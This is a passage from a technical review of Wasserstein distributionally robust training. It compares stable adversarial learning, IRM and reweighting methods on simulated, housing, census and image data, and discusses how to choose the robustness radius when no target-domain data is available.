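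A transport cost fitted to one dataset reflects which features predict the label there, so it may protect the wrong features from change. If most photographs of waterbirds show water, the background separates the classes well, and the fitted cost of changing it is high. The attacker then leaves the background unchanged, so the network can keep relying on it. The fitted cost may improve predictions on new data from the same source, which was the main aim of Blanchet and colleagues, but it can make the network more likely to fail on photographs from a new location.

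Liu and colleagues use several training environments to find out which features are unstable. In their method, stable adversarial learning (SAL), feature i has a weight wᵢ ≥ 1, and the cost is

c_w(x, x′) = Σᵢ wᵢ²(xᵢ − x′ᵢ)².

Training alternates between updating the model and updating the feature weights. The model is trained as in WRM while the weights are held fixed. The weights are then adjusted to lower the average loss over the environments plus α times the largest difference in loss between any two of them, where α now sets the importance of even performance. The method works out how a weight affects this total by tracing its effect on the perturbed examples, then on the model's parameters and finally on the losses. A feature's weight should rise if perturbing the feature makes the model fail everywhere, and stay near 1 if perturbing it removes a difference between the environments.

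In one simulation, the target influenced the unstable features, and this influence weakened from the first environment to the tenth. The methods were trained on the first three environments. The table shows average prediction errors over 15 runs, including those for invariant risk minimisation (IRM), which searches for a single predictor that is optimal in every training environment.

| Method | Environment 1, five unstable features | Environment 10, five unstable features | Environment 10, one unstable feature |
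|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.281 | 0.824 | 0.580 |
| Wasserstein, equal weights | 0.282 | 1.165 | 0.596 |
| IRM | 0.287 | 0.504 | 0.394 |
| SAL | 0.324 | 0.458 | 0.294 |

Plain Wasserstein training did worse than ordinary training in environment 10. It did slightly better in a different simulation, where biased sampling created the misleading correlation. At the strongest bias, its error was 0.532, compared with 0.572 for ordinary training and 0.452 for SAL. The shape of the ball therefore mattered more in these simulations than whether training used a Wasserstein ball.

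Liu and colleagues also tested on house prices in King County, Washington State, training on homes built between 1900 and 1919 and testing on later ones. Plain Wasserstein training again gave steady but high errors, while SAL had the lowest average error and the least variation. SAL did slightly worse than plain Wasserstein training and IRM on the periods closest to the training data, so its advantage came from the larger shifts. The comparison may make plain Wasserstein training look worse than it is, because the smallest radius they tried for it was ρ = 1. With standardised features, this is enough to move one feature of every house by a standard deviation.

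The SAL paper's only test on images used coloured digits whose colour predicted the label in training but was misleading in the test. Test accuracy was 8.5% with ordinary training, 48% with plain Wasserstein training, 51% with IRM and 57% with SAL. Guessing gives 50%, and a classifier that recognised the shapes perfectly would score about 80%, because a fifth of the labels were wrong. The two Wasserstein methods used 128 features from a pretrained convolutional network, while the other two methods trained the whole network at once, so the difference between SAL and IRM may come partly from the training procedure.

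*Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Nonparametric Regression* (2025) also uses artificial shifts. It reports that Wasserstein training had lower errors than ordinary training on MNIST for nearly all the perturbations tested. Between 10% and 30% of the training images were perturbed, and the share was twice as high in the test sets. This measures how well the method performs when a familiar perturbation becomes more frequent, which is easier than handling a new one.

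### Natural shifts in tabular data

The most extensive evidence on natural shifts comes from census, traffic and accident records. In *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts*, Liu, Wang and colleagues trained 22 methods in more than 86,000 configurations and tested them on data from other places or years. To separate changes in the inputs from changes in the relation between inputs and labels (Y|X-shifts), they compared that relation on inputs common to the training and test data. The table shows how much accuracy the best configuration of XGBoost, a method based on decision trees, lost in six cases, and how much of the loss they attributed to Y|X-shifts.

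| Task | Change | Accuracy lost (points) | Share due to Y\|X-shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | California to Puerto Rico | 10.3 | 89% |
| Moving house | Mississippi to Hawaii | 8.3 | 82% |
| Taxi journeys | New York to Bogotá | 16.1 | 100% |
| Public health insurance | Nebraska to Louisiana | 16.5 | 62% |
| Traffic accidents | California to Oregon | 21.6 | 60% |
| Public health insurance | 2010 to 2017 | 6.4 | 13% |

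In 87% of the 169 dataset pairs with a loss of more than 8 points, Y|X-shifts, which are changes in how the label depends on the inputs, accounted for over half of the loss. An attacker who cannot change labels is a poor model of such shifts. The researchers suspect that missing variables are the main cause, because an unrecorded economic factor can change the meaning of the recorded ones. They expect strong Y|X-shifts to be less common in images, because an image usually contains what a person needs to label it. The results are therefore a reason for caution with tabular data, but they do not rule out a benefit for image classifiers.

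The August 2025 version of *Rethinking Distribution Shifts* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2023) expands the study to 8 datasets, 172 pairs of distributions and 45 methods. It concludes that robust methods do no better than ordinary ones. The type of model and the tuning of its settings had a larger effect than the choice of ambiguity set or its radius. These findings cover distributionally robust methods as a group and do not isolate the effect of Wasserstein balls on neural networks.

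Many robust methods only reweight the training data, so their scores are not evidence about Wasserstein training. χ²-DRO limits how far the weights can move from equal, measured by squared deviation. KL-DRO uses the Kullback-Leibler divergence instead, and CVaR-DRO minimises the average loss on the worst-predicted fraction of the data. *Parameter-Efficient Distributionally Robust Adaptation of Tabular Foundation Models under Subpopulation Shift* (2026) compares these three methods with an ordinary neural network and with XGBoost. The table gives averages over five datasets.

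| Method | Mean score | Score on the worst group |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary neural network | 72.1 | 44.7 |
| XGBoost | 72.9 | 46.0 |
| CVaR-DRO | 69.1 | 45.6 |
| χ²-DRO | 70.0 | 47.8 |
| KL-DRO | 69.0 | 43.2 |

All three reweighting methods have lower mean scores than the ordinary network, but two of them do better on the worst group. XGBoost beats the ordinary network on both measures without a robust objective. This fits Wang and colleagues' finding that the choice of model matters more than the robust objective.

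How much a method helps also depends on how the image data shifts. *OoD Bench* (2022) distinguishes diversity shifts, such as digits in a new visual style, from correlation shifts, such as colours that stop predicting the label. Most of the algorithms it compares beat ordinary training on at most one kind of shift. Success on the digit datasets used by Volpi and colleagues is therefore weak evidence that a method will also ignore a misleading background.

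### Choosing γ or ρ without target data

A user who trains on one distribution and expects another cannot directly measure which radius is best. Cross-validation on the original data estimates performance without a shift, so it tends to favour a radius that is too small for a large change. Volpi and colleagues acknowledge that γ "cannot be properly cross-validated" in their setting. They trained seven digit classifiers with γ between 10⁻⁶ and 1 and, for each test image, used the most confident one. This ensemble did better than single models on several new domains but not on USPS. It can fail when a network is confidently wrong about an unfamiliar image.

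Blanchet and colleagues describe another rule for choosing the radius, based on statistical theory. They collect the parameters that are optimal for at least one distribution in the ball and choose the smallest radius at which this set contains the true parameters with, say, 95% confidence. In linear regression, this radius, measured as an average squared distance, shrinks in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of training examples. This is sensible for sampling error, which also shrinks as the dataset grows. But the difference between two hospitals does not shrink when one of them collects more records, so the rule gives no protection against a change of hospital.

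A penalty γ high enough to give the search a single peak makes the computation reliable. But Abdollahpoorrostam, Cuturi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Brenier Meets Adversarial Training* that it also keeps the perturbed examples close to the originals, so robust training becomes almost ordinary training. They argue that useful values of γ are far below this threshold. At those values, the search can miss the best perturbations and incur unnecessary transport cost.

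Suppose gradient ascent moves two examples with the same label from (0, 0) to (4, 1) and from (3, 0) to (1, 1). The squared distances add up to 22. Swapping the destinations gives the same perturbed data and the same loss, but reduces the total to 4. Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues prove that the attack falls short of the best penalised value by at least γ times the average excess squared distance per example, which is 9γ here. One of their remedies alternates gradient ascent with reassigning the destinations, and another represents all the moves by a neural network that cannot produce this excess. They report better robustness on CIFAR-10 and on control tasks with uncertain physical parameters. A stronger attack makes low values of γ more usable, but the user still has to decide how large a shift to expect.

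Data from several sites or years make it easier to choose γ. A user can train on all but one site or year, test on the one left out, and choose the γ that does best on average over all such splits. This works if the next change resembles the earlier ones. Measuring the Wasserstein distance between the sites instead would overstate the shift, because in high dimensions even two samples from the same distribution are far apart.

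Published comparisons can hide this problem if researchers choose the settings after seeing the test results. *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) warns that common test procedures may leak information about the test domain. In the digit experiment with four rounds, accuracy on SVHN is 34.6% with the best γ and 30.4% with the worst. Choosing the best γ afterwards would add up to 4.2 points that a user without SVHN labels could not count on.

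A few labelled examples from the new site may therefore help more than a better rule for choosing the radius. *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts* reports that even a small validation set from the target distribution helped considerably. Such a set can also reveal a Y|X-shift. The user then needs new training data or additional variables, because no choice of γ will correct the labels.
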